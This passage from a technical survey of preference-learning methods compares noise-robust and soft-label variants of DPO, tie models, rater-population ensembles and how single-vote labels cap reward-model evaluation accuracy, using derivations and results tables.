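When $\eta = 0.9$ and the model gives both responses equal probability, $w$ is 0.9 and the loss matches conservative DPO with a 10% flip rate. But $w$ rises with the margin, so the target margin is always 2.2 nats above the current one, and training on a single pair would increase its margin without limit. The method helps when the model gives the recorded choice a very low probability, because it then almost ignores the label. At a probability of 1%, $w$ is 0.08 and the gradient weight is 0.07, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The gradient weight is $w - \sigma(m)$, which is positive whenever $\eta$ is above one half, so a low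 $w$ does not reverse the direction of training, although Cao and colleagues write that it does.

On UltraFeedback prompts, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% under DPO to 35.5%. These data have no rater identities, so the method treated all labels as coming from one rater. Most of the gain disappeared when the initial reliability was changed from 0.9 to 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, which gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%.

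MultiPref is a better test because it identifies its 227 raters. On this dataset, RE-PO improved the same measure from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. It also assigned low reliability to a minority of raters. Because RE-PO assumes one correct answer per pair, its reliability estimates don't distinguish careless raters from those with unusual tastes.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that a pair has no correct winner. Their method divides each pair's weight among three states: clean, flipped and tied. It standardizes the margin against its running average and spread to get a score $z$, then sets

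$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto a_1 e^{z/s}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_2 e^{-z/s}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_3 e^{-|z|/t},$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are starting weights and $s$ and $t$ control how quickly the evidence counts. The clean part of the loss is $\ell(m)$, the flipped part is $\ell(-m)$ and the tied part is $\ell(-|m|)$, which pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO and mixes in the correction later, more strongly where one state dominates.

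Unlike RE-PO, this method can reverse a label. It has no fixed target for our pair, because $z$ depends on the other pairs in training. A pair with a positive but below-average margin counts as evidence of a flip even though the model's ranking matches the label. This may be why the weight on flips exceeds the share of labels reversed. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of labels, the flipped state received 26.5% of the weight, and at 30% it received 47%. Doubtful labels in the original UltraFeedback data may also contribute. Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as calibrated probabilities.

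They compared six methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as the judge. The average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5% for PLC-DPO, 55.5% for noise-corrected DPO, 49.2% for RE-PO and 46.7% for ROPO. RE-PO and ROPO had both beaten DPO in their own papers, so such gains may not hold under a different training setup, and PLC-DPO has not yet been tested under one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers from one of the models, PLC-DPO scored 56.75% and ROPO 56.5%.

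### What injected flips measure

Most evidence that these methods handle noise comes from experiments in which researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews that a sentiment classifier had scored from 0 to 1, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for the noise-corrected loss, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. This setting matches the theory exactly because each pair has one true answer and the flip rate is known.

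Liang and colleagues reversed labels in UltraFeedback and measured Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval:

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| IPO | 88.5% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

IPO's performance fell less than DPO's as more labels were flipped, but IPO was never clearly better. At the 40% flip rate, ROPO's loss alone reached 86.3%, so most of ROPO's advantage over DPO came from the loss, although Liang and colleagues call the filtering its most effective part. On Reddit TL;DR, ROPO beat DPO by 16 points without any added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy, but the extra pairs with newly generated responses could also have helped.

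Reversing preference labels sometimes hardly matters. Devanathan and colleagues ran DPO on Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4-Turbo labels, and the score was 6.99 with no labels reversed, 7.08 with half reversed and 6.98 with three quarters reversed. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response is better, so the direction of the preferences wasn't what improved the model in that experiment. On the much larger UltraFeedback dataset, the score fell steadily from 7.23 to 5.93 over the same range.

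Cho and colleagues' hardest test reversed 30% of the labels. A small Qwen model trained on these labels with PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original labels. The win rate was 56.9% for ROPO, 38.8% for RE-PO and 26.9% for noise-corrected DPO. The benchmark has only 80 questions, and both PLC-DPO and ROPO scored higher with 20% of labels reversed than with 5%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better.

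Random flips don't resemble disagreement between raters, because they mainly change the preference probabilities of obvious pairs, while raters disagree mostly on close ones. Reversing 20% of labels at random lowers a preference probability of 0.99 to 0.79, but one of 0.55 only to 0.53. A reversed label on an obvious pair is also easy to detect, because it contradicts what the model has learned from similar pairs. On a close pair, either label is plausible, so disagreement may not mean that one of the labels is wrong.

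Liang and colleagues' theory shows how much harder it is to identify reversed labels when raters are closely divided. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of raters prefer one response, the DPO loss is guaranteed to separate reversed labels from correct ones only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. If 95% of raters prefer one response, the limit is 18 points. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, addresses the assumption of uniform flips with a loss that depends on the individual pair.

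Cho and colleagues came closer to real ambiguity by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of ties rose. They also checked the tie weight against MultiPref's human labels, where it averaged 0.081 on pairs with unanimous raters, 0.090 on pairs where raters diverged and 0.100 on pairs that most raters called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but they differ so little that the weight barely distinguishes contested pairs from agreed ones.

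## Training on graded labels

A developer who has several votes on a pair, or a judge's token probabilities, can give the pair its own soft label and put it straight into the loss. With $m$ again A's reward minus B's, the soft label $\hat p$ for response A takes the place of the share of recorded labels that favor A:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = -\hat p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is conservative DPO with a separate label for each pair instead of one assumed flip rate. A label of 0.8 on the basil question therefore gives the correct target of 13.9 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. But the target is only as accurate as the label, and the numbers developers use as soft labels measure different things.

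### Where the numbers come from

| Source | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Four of five raters pick A: 0.8 | How a population of raters would choose, with sampling error |
| Stated strength | "Slightly better": 0.75 | How strongly one rater feels |
| Token probability | The judge gives "(1)" 80% of the probability of the two verdicts | How often one judge would choose A with one prompt |
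| Score gap | A judge scores A 8 and B 7 | How much better one judge rates A, on that judge's scale |
| Reward-model output | $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards | What a fitted model predicts about the labels it learned from |

Only vote shares directly estimate how a group of people would choose, and the estimate is rough. With five votes and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.18. Processing the votes can also bias the estimate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side and discards pairs that split evenly. If four people vote and the true probability is 0.6, discarding the 2–2 splits raises the average label to 0.65. In one of the paper's datasets, the votes come from ten reward models, so the share measures disagreement between models.

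Converting a score gap into a probability requires choosing a scale. A gap of one point gives 0.73 if a point equals one unit of reward, and 0.62 if it equals half a unit. Rescaling a reward model's outputs changes the probabilities in the same way. A reward model that has memorized its hard labels will also return soft labels close to 0 or 1.

### Grades from a single rater

Developers often collect a rater's strength of preference and then discard it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose raters chose among four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained only on comparisons rated at the top two levels and treated those two levels as the same.

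Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number and use it as $\hat p$. They assume only that the grades for a pair average out to its preference probability. Since $\ell_{\text{soft}}$ is linear in the label, the expected loss then has the same minimum as with hard labels, but the labels are less noisy. With a preference probability of 0.8, a hard label has a variance of 0.16. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, grades meet the assumption if, for example, 40% are 0.5 and 60% are 1. Their variance is then 0.06, so one grade carries about as much information as 2.7 hard labels.

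Real grades may not average out correctly. Suppose that the 70% of raters who always prefer the short basil answer call it "better" (1), the 10% who always prefer the long one call the short one "worse" (0), and the 20% who waver say "same" (0.5). The average is 0.8, as required. If the 70% have only a mild preference and say "slightly better" (0.75), the average falls to 0.625, although everyone would make the same choices. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. But this asks raters to predict other people's choices rather than report their own.

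Their experiments avoid the difficulty by simulating the grades from a large reward model's probabilities. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs differ from the training data, a small Llama model's accuracy was 76.7% with hard labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Accuracy on pairs like the training data barely changed. The experiments therefore show how much unbiased grades would help, but they don't test whether people can provide them.

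A second experiment replaced some of the hard labels with ties, which count as 0.5. This mainly reduced the model's extreme overconfidence. Without ties, a small Gemma model had an average loss of 6.48 against the simulated probabilities, while guessing 0.5 every time would have given 0.69. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss fell to 0.60 and RewardBench accuracy rose by less than two points. With larger shares of ties, accuracy was slightly lower than without them.

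### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the soft label differently. In place of the chosen response's probability, Furuta and colleagues put a weighted geometric average of the probabilities of both responses, $\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}$, where $y_1$ is the response with the higher label. The rejected response gets the same average with the weights swapped. They treat the constants that would normalize these averages as fixed and ignore them. In the difference of logarithms, $y_1$ then has weight $\hat p - (1-\hat p)$, and $y_2$ has the opposite weight, so the loss becomes

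$$\ell_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p - 1)\,h\big),$$

where $h$ is again the change in the log-ratio of the two responses. A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO. A label of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so the pair has no effect on training.

This method differs from conservative DPO in its gradient. The table gives the factor that scales each update for a pair with a soft label of 0.8, at $\beta = 0.1$.

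| Change in log-ratio, $h$ | DPO: $1-\sigma(\beta h)$ | Conservative DPO: $\hat p - \sigma(\beta h)$ | Geometric DPO: $(2\hat p-1)\big(1-\sigma(\beta(2\hat p-1)h)\big)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 13.9 nats | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 46 nats | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.04 |

The conservative and geometric weights start out equal for every label, because $(2\hat p-1)/2 = \hat p - \tfrac12$. Conservative DPO stops at 13.9 nats, the correct change for this label, where geometric DPO's weight is still 90% of DPO's. Geometric averaging slows the early growth of the margin but sets no finite target for any label above one half. Beyond about 16 nats, its weight exceeds DPO's, because the factor of 0.6 also makes the logistic function flatten later. If plain gradient descent adjusted only this log-ratio, the log-ratio would be smaller under geometric DPO than under DPO until about 25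 nats, and larger after that.

The same averaging can be applied to IPO. In Furuta and colleagues' version, geometric IPO multiplies each pair's squared loss by $(2\hat p-1)^2$ and leaves the target at 5 nats, so uncertain pairs have less influence but the same target as certain ones. A version of IPO that put the soft label in the target would instead have a target of 3 nats at a label of 0.8.

Furuta and colleagues used a larger coefficient $\beta$ with the geometric loss than with DPO. On one dataset, the best values were 0.3 for the geometric loss and 0.1 for DPO. At those settings, pairs with labels above 0.67 start with a larger gradient than under DPO, and pairs with labels below 0.67 start with a smaller one. The researchers describe this as an implicit filter on the data.

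### What geometric averaging gained

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. To get more moderate labels, they used the closer TL;DR and HH pairs they had built. They made another dataset from Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday tasks such as seeing a movie, by pairing human-written plans with PaLM 2-L's. The hard labels for DPO and IPO also came from PaLM 2-L, so the methods differed only in whether they used its uncertainty. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answer to its own.

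| Method | TL;DR | HH, helpful | HH, harmless | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% |
| Geometric IPO | 21.9% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58.7% |

Geometric averaging improved both DPO and IPO on every dataset, usually by two or three points. The choice of base loss mattered more. Plain IPO with hard labels beat geometric DPO on three of the four datasets but lost by 29 points on the fourth.

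Furuta and colleagues report larger gains for geometric DPO where moderate labels are common, but they average these gains over comparisons that include conservative DPO, which did badly there. When they removed all Plasma Plan labels of 0.8 or more, geometric DPO won 86.9% of comparisons, DPO 84.8% and conservative DPO 68.6%. Geometric DPO's lead over DPO was no bigger than on HH. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and the answers the models were compared against, and it judged the comparisons, so the results show better agreement with PaLM 2-L. Furuta and colleagues leave training on real human votes to future work.

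### The best predictions and the worse text

Conservative DPO predicted the judge's labels on Plasma Plan more accurately than the other two DPO variants, averaged over three kinds of test pair, but its plans were the worst of the three. DPO predicted 94.0% of labels correctly on pairs like its training data, but only 61.6% on pairs with plans by GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs with plans by GPT-3.5.

Furuta and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. They illustrate it with 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from first to last. The reference data have two peaks, one among the low-reward actions. Conservative DPO fits the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy still puts the most probability on the low-reward peak. The DPO and geometric DPO policies move towards the high-reward actions.

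But conservative DPO's policy in this example is close to the correct solution of the KL-penalized objective, and the other two losses do better by exaggerating the rewards. A smaller KL coefficient would also shift the policy towards high rewards, without distorting the preference probabilities. On Plasma Plan, too, the conservative policy may have moved less from its starting point. If so, a smaller coefficient should let it catch up. The result is good evidence that accurate preference probabilities don't guarantee a high win rate, but weaker evidence against training on them.

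### Ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give DPO a third possible label. In one version they replace the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper model from 1967, in which a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$p(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha).$$

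They set $\alpha = \log 3$, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. A tie therefore pulls the margin towards zero, while a single win still pushes it in the winner's favour without limit. If eight of ten raters pick A and two call a tie, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.5. A second version uses the Davidson model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

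For translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For TL;DR, they treated the pair with the smallest DPO margin for each prompt as tied. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if they had winners made the models worse at both tasks. The two tie models performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

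When a model was trained with DPO only on clear pairs, at $\beta = 0.1$, its margins on unseen tied translation pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. It therefore gave most of these pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1, in a more or less arbitrary direction. The Rao–Kupper version of DPO reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

These ties come from scores, so they indicate similar quality. Human ties would need more care, because the margin is zero both when every rater calls a pair equal and when raters with firm preferences split evenly.

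### When preferences are nearly even

Nath and colleagues argue that DPO underfits pairs with a preference probability near one half, the opposite failure to runaway margins, because it learns equal rewards for the two responses and then ignores the pair. Such pairs are common: Nath and colleagues found equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. Chen and colleagues observed that DPO left the margins of tied training pairs near zero, but zero is the correct margin when a pair really is even.

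Their method, Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), first trains a separate reward model and then trains the policy with the loss

$$\big[(r^*_w - r^*_l) - (\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]^2 \;-\; \alpha\,(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The first term trains the policy network's reward estimates $\hat r$ to match the reward model's finite margin. These estimates come from an extra output layer, so the term affects generated text only through shared weights. In the second term, $p_w = \sigma(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$ measures how strongly the policy favors the chosen response, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ is 0.25 when the policy is undecided and 0.0001 when $p_w = 0.99$, so training concentrates on undecided pairs.

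The factor depends on the policy's uncertainty, not the raters'. When an evenly matched pair has one hard label, the factor pushes the policy towards whichever response the label happens to favor. If $\pi$ is the probability of a whole response, $1-\pi(y_l\mid x)$ is also practically 1, and the second term mostly trains the policy to produce the chosen response.

To test DRDO on uncertain labels, Nath and colleagues split TL;DR into an easy set, with confident raters and very different summaries, and a hard set, with less confident raters and more similar summaries. They trained models on each set and had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries of news articles. DRDO beat DPO in 79.1% of comparisons after training on the easy set and 79.8% after training on the hard set. Because the advantage was about the same on both sets, it probably doesn't come from how DRDO handles uncertain labels. The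 size of the advantage is also doubtful. Human-written summaries beat DPO's 58.5% of the time and DRDO's 52.8%, and under the Bradley–Terry model those rates imply that DRDO would beat DPO only 56% of the time.

### Comparing preferences with each other

Raters may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on the strength of each. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) train on such comparisons in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. If a rater says that A beats B by more than C beats D, the loss for the stronger pair is $-\log\sigma(m_{AB} - m_{CD})$. Training treats the weaker pair's margin, $m_{CD}$, as a constant, since otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also clip $m_{CD}$ to a fixed range, because unlimited margins made training unstable. Even with clipping, the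 loss keeps falling as $m_{AB}$ grows, so $m_{AB}$ has no finite target.

They first derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's score gaps and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The way they sampled the comparisons decided what improved:

| Method | Accuracy on test labels | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with the score gap as a required margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
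| Comparisons between random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Two weaker pairs for every pair | 80.0% | 57.8% |

As with conservative DPO, the method that best predicted labels didn't produce the best text, but here it still beat DPO at both. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that fitting weak preferences makes it fit strong ones less well. Its extra accuracy doesn't seem to come from the strength labels, because replacing them with random ones slightly increased accuracy.

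When GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for 5,000 pairs, the random design had a 62.2% win rate against DPO, while score-gap margins had 56.9%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the score gaps only 75.4% of the time, so strength labels also often disagree.

### Letting the strength vary

MixDPO needs no extra labels. Imai and colleagues treat $\beta$, which determines how sharply choices respond to a difference in reward, as a random quantity, and average over it inside the loss:

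$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

They learn the distribution of $\beta$, either log-normal or gamma, along with the policy. Every positive $\beta$ favors the same response, so the model can describe raters who differ in decisiveness but not raters with opposite tastes, such as the 10% who always want the long basil answer. With a hard label, there is again no finite target. If $\beta$ is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, a change of 46 nats gives a predicted probability of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, so the loss keeps pushing the policy for longer.

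On PRISM, whose prompts invite disagreement about values, a Pythia model's win rate against its starting point rose from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with the log-normal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On HH, the log-normal version gained about two points over DPO, within the margin of error for 425 prompts. The gamma version lowered the win rate from DPO's 69.3% to 58.2%, and with a Llama model from 71.6% to 54.9%. Imai and colleagues expected the method to reduce to ordinary DPO on more uniform data like HH. The learned spread of $\beta$ did shrink there, but this didn't prevent the gamma version's losses.

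### Several reward models for one population

All these methods train one policy, which has to compromise between people with opposite tastes. Halpern and colleagues train several weighted reward models, so that the total weight of the models that score a response higher than its alternative matches the share of raters who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration. For the basil question, a model with weight 0.8 that scores the short answer higher and a model with weight 0.2 that scores the long answer higher would match the population exactly. Each reward model then trains its own policy, and the system can offer the user both answers or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

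Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for one prompt with known vote shares. They therefore add models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

On all four datasets tested, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single deterministic reward model could reach. A single deterministic model counts as predicting 1 for the response it scores higher and 0 for the other, so on the basil question, where the vote share is 0.8, its squared error is at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$. That baseline is easy to beat when predicting vote shares, since one Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 1.39 predicts 0.8 and has no error on the same question. The ensemble's main advantage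 is that its separate policies can serve people with different tastes.

### More votes or more pairs

Vote shares are expensive to collect because each pair needs several votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a large reward-model project, puts the cost of each human-annotated pair at 10 to 70 US cents. At that price, 50,000 votes cost 5,000 to 35,000 dollars, which would pay for five votes on each of 10,000 pairs or one vote on each of 50,000.

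If new pairs cost nothing, collecting one vote per pair is a more efficient way to learn a pattern that many pairs share than collecting several votes on fewer pairs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 votes to estimate how often people prefer short answers. The average preference probability is 0.7, and it varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 pairs and one vote each, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. With 200 pairs and five votes each, it is 1.9 points, because the extra votes reduce the noise within each pair but leave fewer pairs to average over.

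Single votes can even train a calibrated ensemble in principle. Halpern and colleagues show that using $n$ votes per pair adds the average of $p^*(1-p^*)/n$ to the expected squared error. For the basil question, this term is 0.16 with one vote and 0.04 with four. The added error is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one is best on average, but noisier labels make the best one harder to find with a finite dataset.

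No published experiment appears to have compared models trained on more preference pairs with models trained on more votes per pair, while holding the total number of votes fixed. Sun and colleagues separately varied the noise and the number of labels on HH prompts. Liu and colleagues compared graded with hard labels on the same number of pairs, which doesn't account for the extra votes that graded labels would need.

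The closest evidence comes from other tasks, and it conflicts. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) studied image classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They prove that labeling many images once each is better than labeling fewer images several times if the workers are accurate enough, and their experiments support this. Like RE-PO, their method estimates each worker's reliability and assumes one correct label per item, so on preference data it would underestimate the reliability of workers with unusual tastes.

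*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) found the reverse when predicting the length of a language model's answers. With the same total number of samples, three samples for each of about 1,263 prompts gave an average error of 57.8 tokens for one model, compared with 67.9 for an earlier method that used one sample from every prompt. The two results also differ in prediction method. Answer lengths can also vary far more than a vote between two options.

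In experiments with a simulated judge, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited budget is better spent on pairs with small predicted reward margins. A single human vote is also least likely to be repeated on these pairs, so they are a natural place for extra votes. Adding cheap pairs can achieve very little. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set hardly improved the reward model.

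## What fixed labels do to evaluation

Like a training label, a test label usually comes from one rater judging the pair once. Even a predictor with the exact preference probability for every pair would therefore get some test labels wrong.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a predictor knows that 80% of raters prefer the short basil answer. Its best strategy is to predict the short answer every time, which matches a new rater's label 80% of the time. In general, the best prediction is whichever response most raters prefer. The accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor can reach on labels that are single draws, is therefore

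$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the preference probability of one response and the average is over pairs. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use the equivalent formula for the lowest possible error, the average of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

The highest accuracy a model can reach is usually above the rate at which raters agree with each other. On the basil question, a model that always picks the more popular answer matches a rater's label 80% of the time. A second rater matches the first only 68% of the time, because the second rater sometimes picks the less popular answer too.

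The agreement rate $a$ still restricts where the ceiling can be. If $d$ is the distance of $p$ from one half, the ceiling is $\tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}[d]$ and the agreement rate is $\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$. Since $d$ can't exceed one half, it follows that

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\big(a-\tfrac12\big)}.$$

At 63% agreement, the accuracy ceiling ranges from 63%, if every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip, to 75.5%, if all pairs have the same preference probability. A model with 63% accuracy would be at the ceiling in the first case and more than 12 points below it in the second.

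### What scores above 70% rule out

Cui and colleagues report that their reward model, UltraRM, reaches 71.0% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and they quote 72.0% for Meta's Llama 2 reward model. If the 63% figure for HH measured agreement among the people who labeled the test set, these scores would rule out the mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. The probability that a labeler chooses the favored response would have to average at least 0.72 across pairs, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.13.

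But the 63% is the rate of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. It is consistent with anywhere from 53% to 100% agreement among the crowdworkers themselves, whose labels make up the test set.

The accuracies raise the lower end of that range. A ceiling of at least 72% requires an average $d$ of at least 0.22, so two crowdworkers must agree at least $0.5 + 2 \times 0.22^2 \approx 60\%$ of the time.

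Even the 60% figure assumes that the model did not learn to predict individual workers' preferences. The HH workers also wrote the user's side of each conversation, so a model trained on HH could learn to recognize a worker's style and predict that worker's taste. In that case, the 72% would partly measure how predictable individual workers are. A version of UltraRM trained only on UltraFeedback could not learn this because it saw no HH labels. It scored 66.7%, which by the same calculation implies an agreement rate of at least 56%.

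None of these scores shows how close the models are to the ceiling. Llama 2's reward model has 70 billion parameters and UltraRM has 13 billion, but the one-point difference between them is weak evidence that little improvement was possible, because they also had different training data and the larger model led by 80.0% to 73.7% on SHP, another set of human preferences.

### Estimating the ceiling from votes

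With several votes per pair, a developer can estimate the ceiling by averaging the majority shares. With one vote per pair, every majority share is 100%, so the estimated ceiling is 100% for any dataset. With a few votes, the estimate is still too high on average. On the basil question, three votes give an average majority share of 84%, four points above the true ceiling. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too low on average. With $n$ votes per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when opinion is lopsided, but it can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when opinion is nearly even.

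*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, a 2026 study of emotion labels, splits each item's annotators into two groups. It estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other, so the same noise can't affect both numbers. Holding out raters can also give a low estimate of the ceiling. If three raters choose the favorite basil answer by majority vote and a fourth supplies the test label, their pick matches that label about 74% of the time, because the majority of three is sometimes wrong. The true ceiling of 80% lies between this low estimate and the high estimate of 84%.

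The votes also have to come from the same labeling process as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The original labels in effect describe the full-size pictures, but about 50 people per image later labeled the shrunken versions for another project. The shrunken pictures are harder to recognize, so the lowest possible error estimated from the later votes is higher than the error an existing model had already achieved. Treating 63% as the ceiling for HH would be a similar mistake. By a fixed rule, the emotion study treats a model that clearly beats the estimated ceiling as a sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, not as superhuman.

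A reward model's probabilities can't replace the votes for estimating the accuracy ceiling. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a ceiling estimated from its confidence would always equal the model's current accuracy. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, a recalibration method, can recover the true ceiling from imperfect probabilities if they rank the items correctly. For preferences, the probabilities would have to rank pairs by how contested they are, and the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did this poorly.

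### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. On the basil question, a margin of 1.39 and a margin of 4.6 both give 80% accuracy. The log-loss, which is the training loss computed on test labels, is 0.50 for the correct margin of 1.39 and 0.93 for the margin of 4.6. The second is worse than the 0.69 from predicting a probability of 0.5 every time.

Log-loss also has a floor, but a lower accuracy ceiling doesn't always mean a higher floor. With 63% agreement, the lowest possible log-loss is 0.56 if all pairs are alike and 0.51 if they are a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. The mixture has the lower accuracy ceiling but allows the lower log-loss, because a perfect predictor has no loss on the unanimous pairs. For squared error, the average of $(\text{label}-\text{prediction})^2$, the floor is $(1-a)/2$, where $a$ is the agreement rate,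 or 0.185 in both cases. A developer can therefore calculate the best possible squared error from the agreement rate alone, but not the best possible accuracy.

Calibration is a weaker test than either loss. If the order of the responses is random, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Developers can also improve calibration after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses histogram binning to do this for open reward models. The method groups similar predictions and replaces each with the frequency observed in its group. The correction, fitted on half of the data, brought predictions closer to the observed frequencies on two datasets. Like the calibration test on HH, it needs only one label per pair, but it can't identify contested pairs.

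### Ranking accuracy

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained policies assign a higher probability to the chosen text than to the rejected text, since a policy has to write text and not just score it as a reward model does. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which $\pi(y_w\mid x) \ge \pi(y_l\mid x)$. This is stricter than checking whether training moved the policy toward the chosen response, because the reference policy may have given the rejected response a lead too large for that shift to reverse.

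Chen and colleagues also worked out how well a perfectly fitted policy would do. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, the log-odds of that share take the place of the reward margin in the solution of the KL-penalized objective, which gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

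The ideal ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1. With one rater per pair, $\alpha$ is always 1, so the ratio is infinite and the ideal is 100% for any dataset and any reference policy. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one person's choice with a deterministic preference, and used a validation set from AlpacaFarm in which four people had judged each pair. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues gave the losing response a share of 0.001 to keep the ratio finite.

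| Model | Whole response: measured | Whole response: ideal | Per-token average: measured | Per-token average: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

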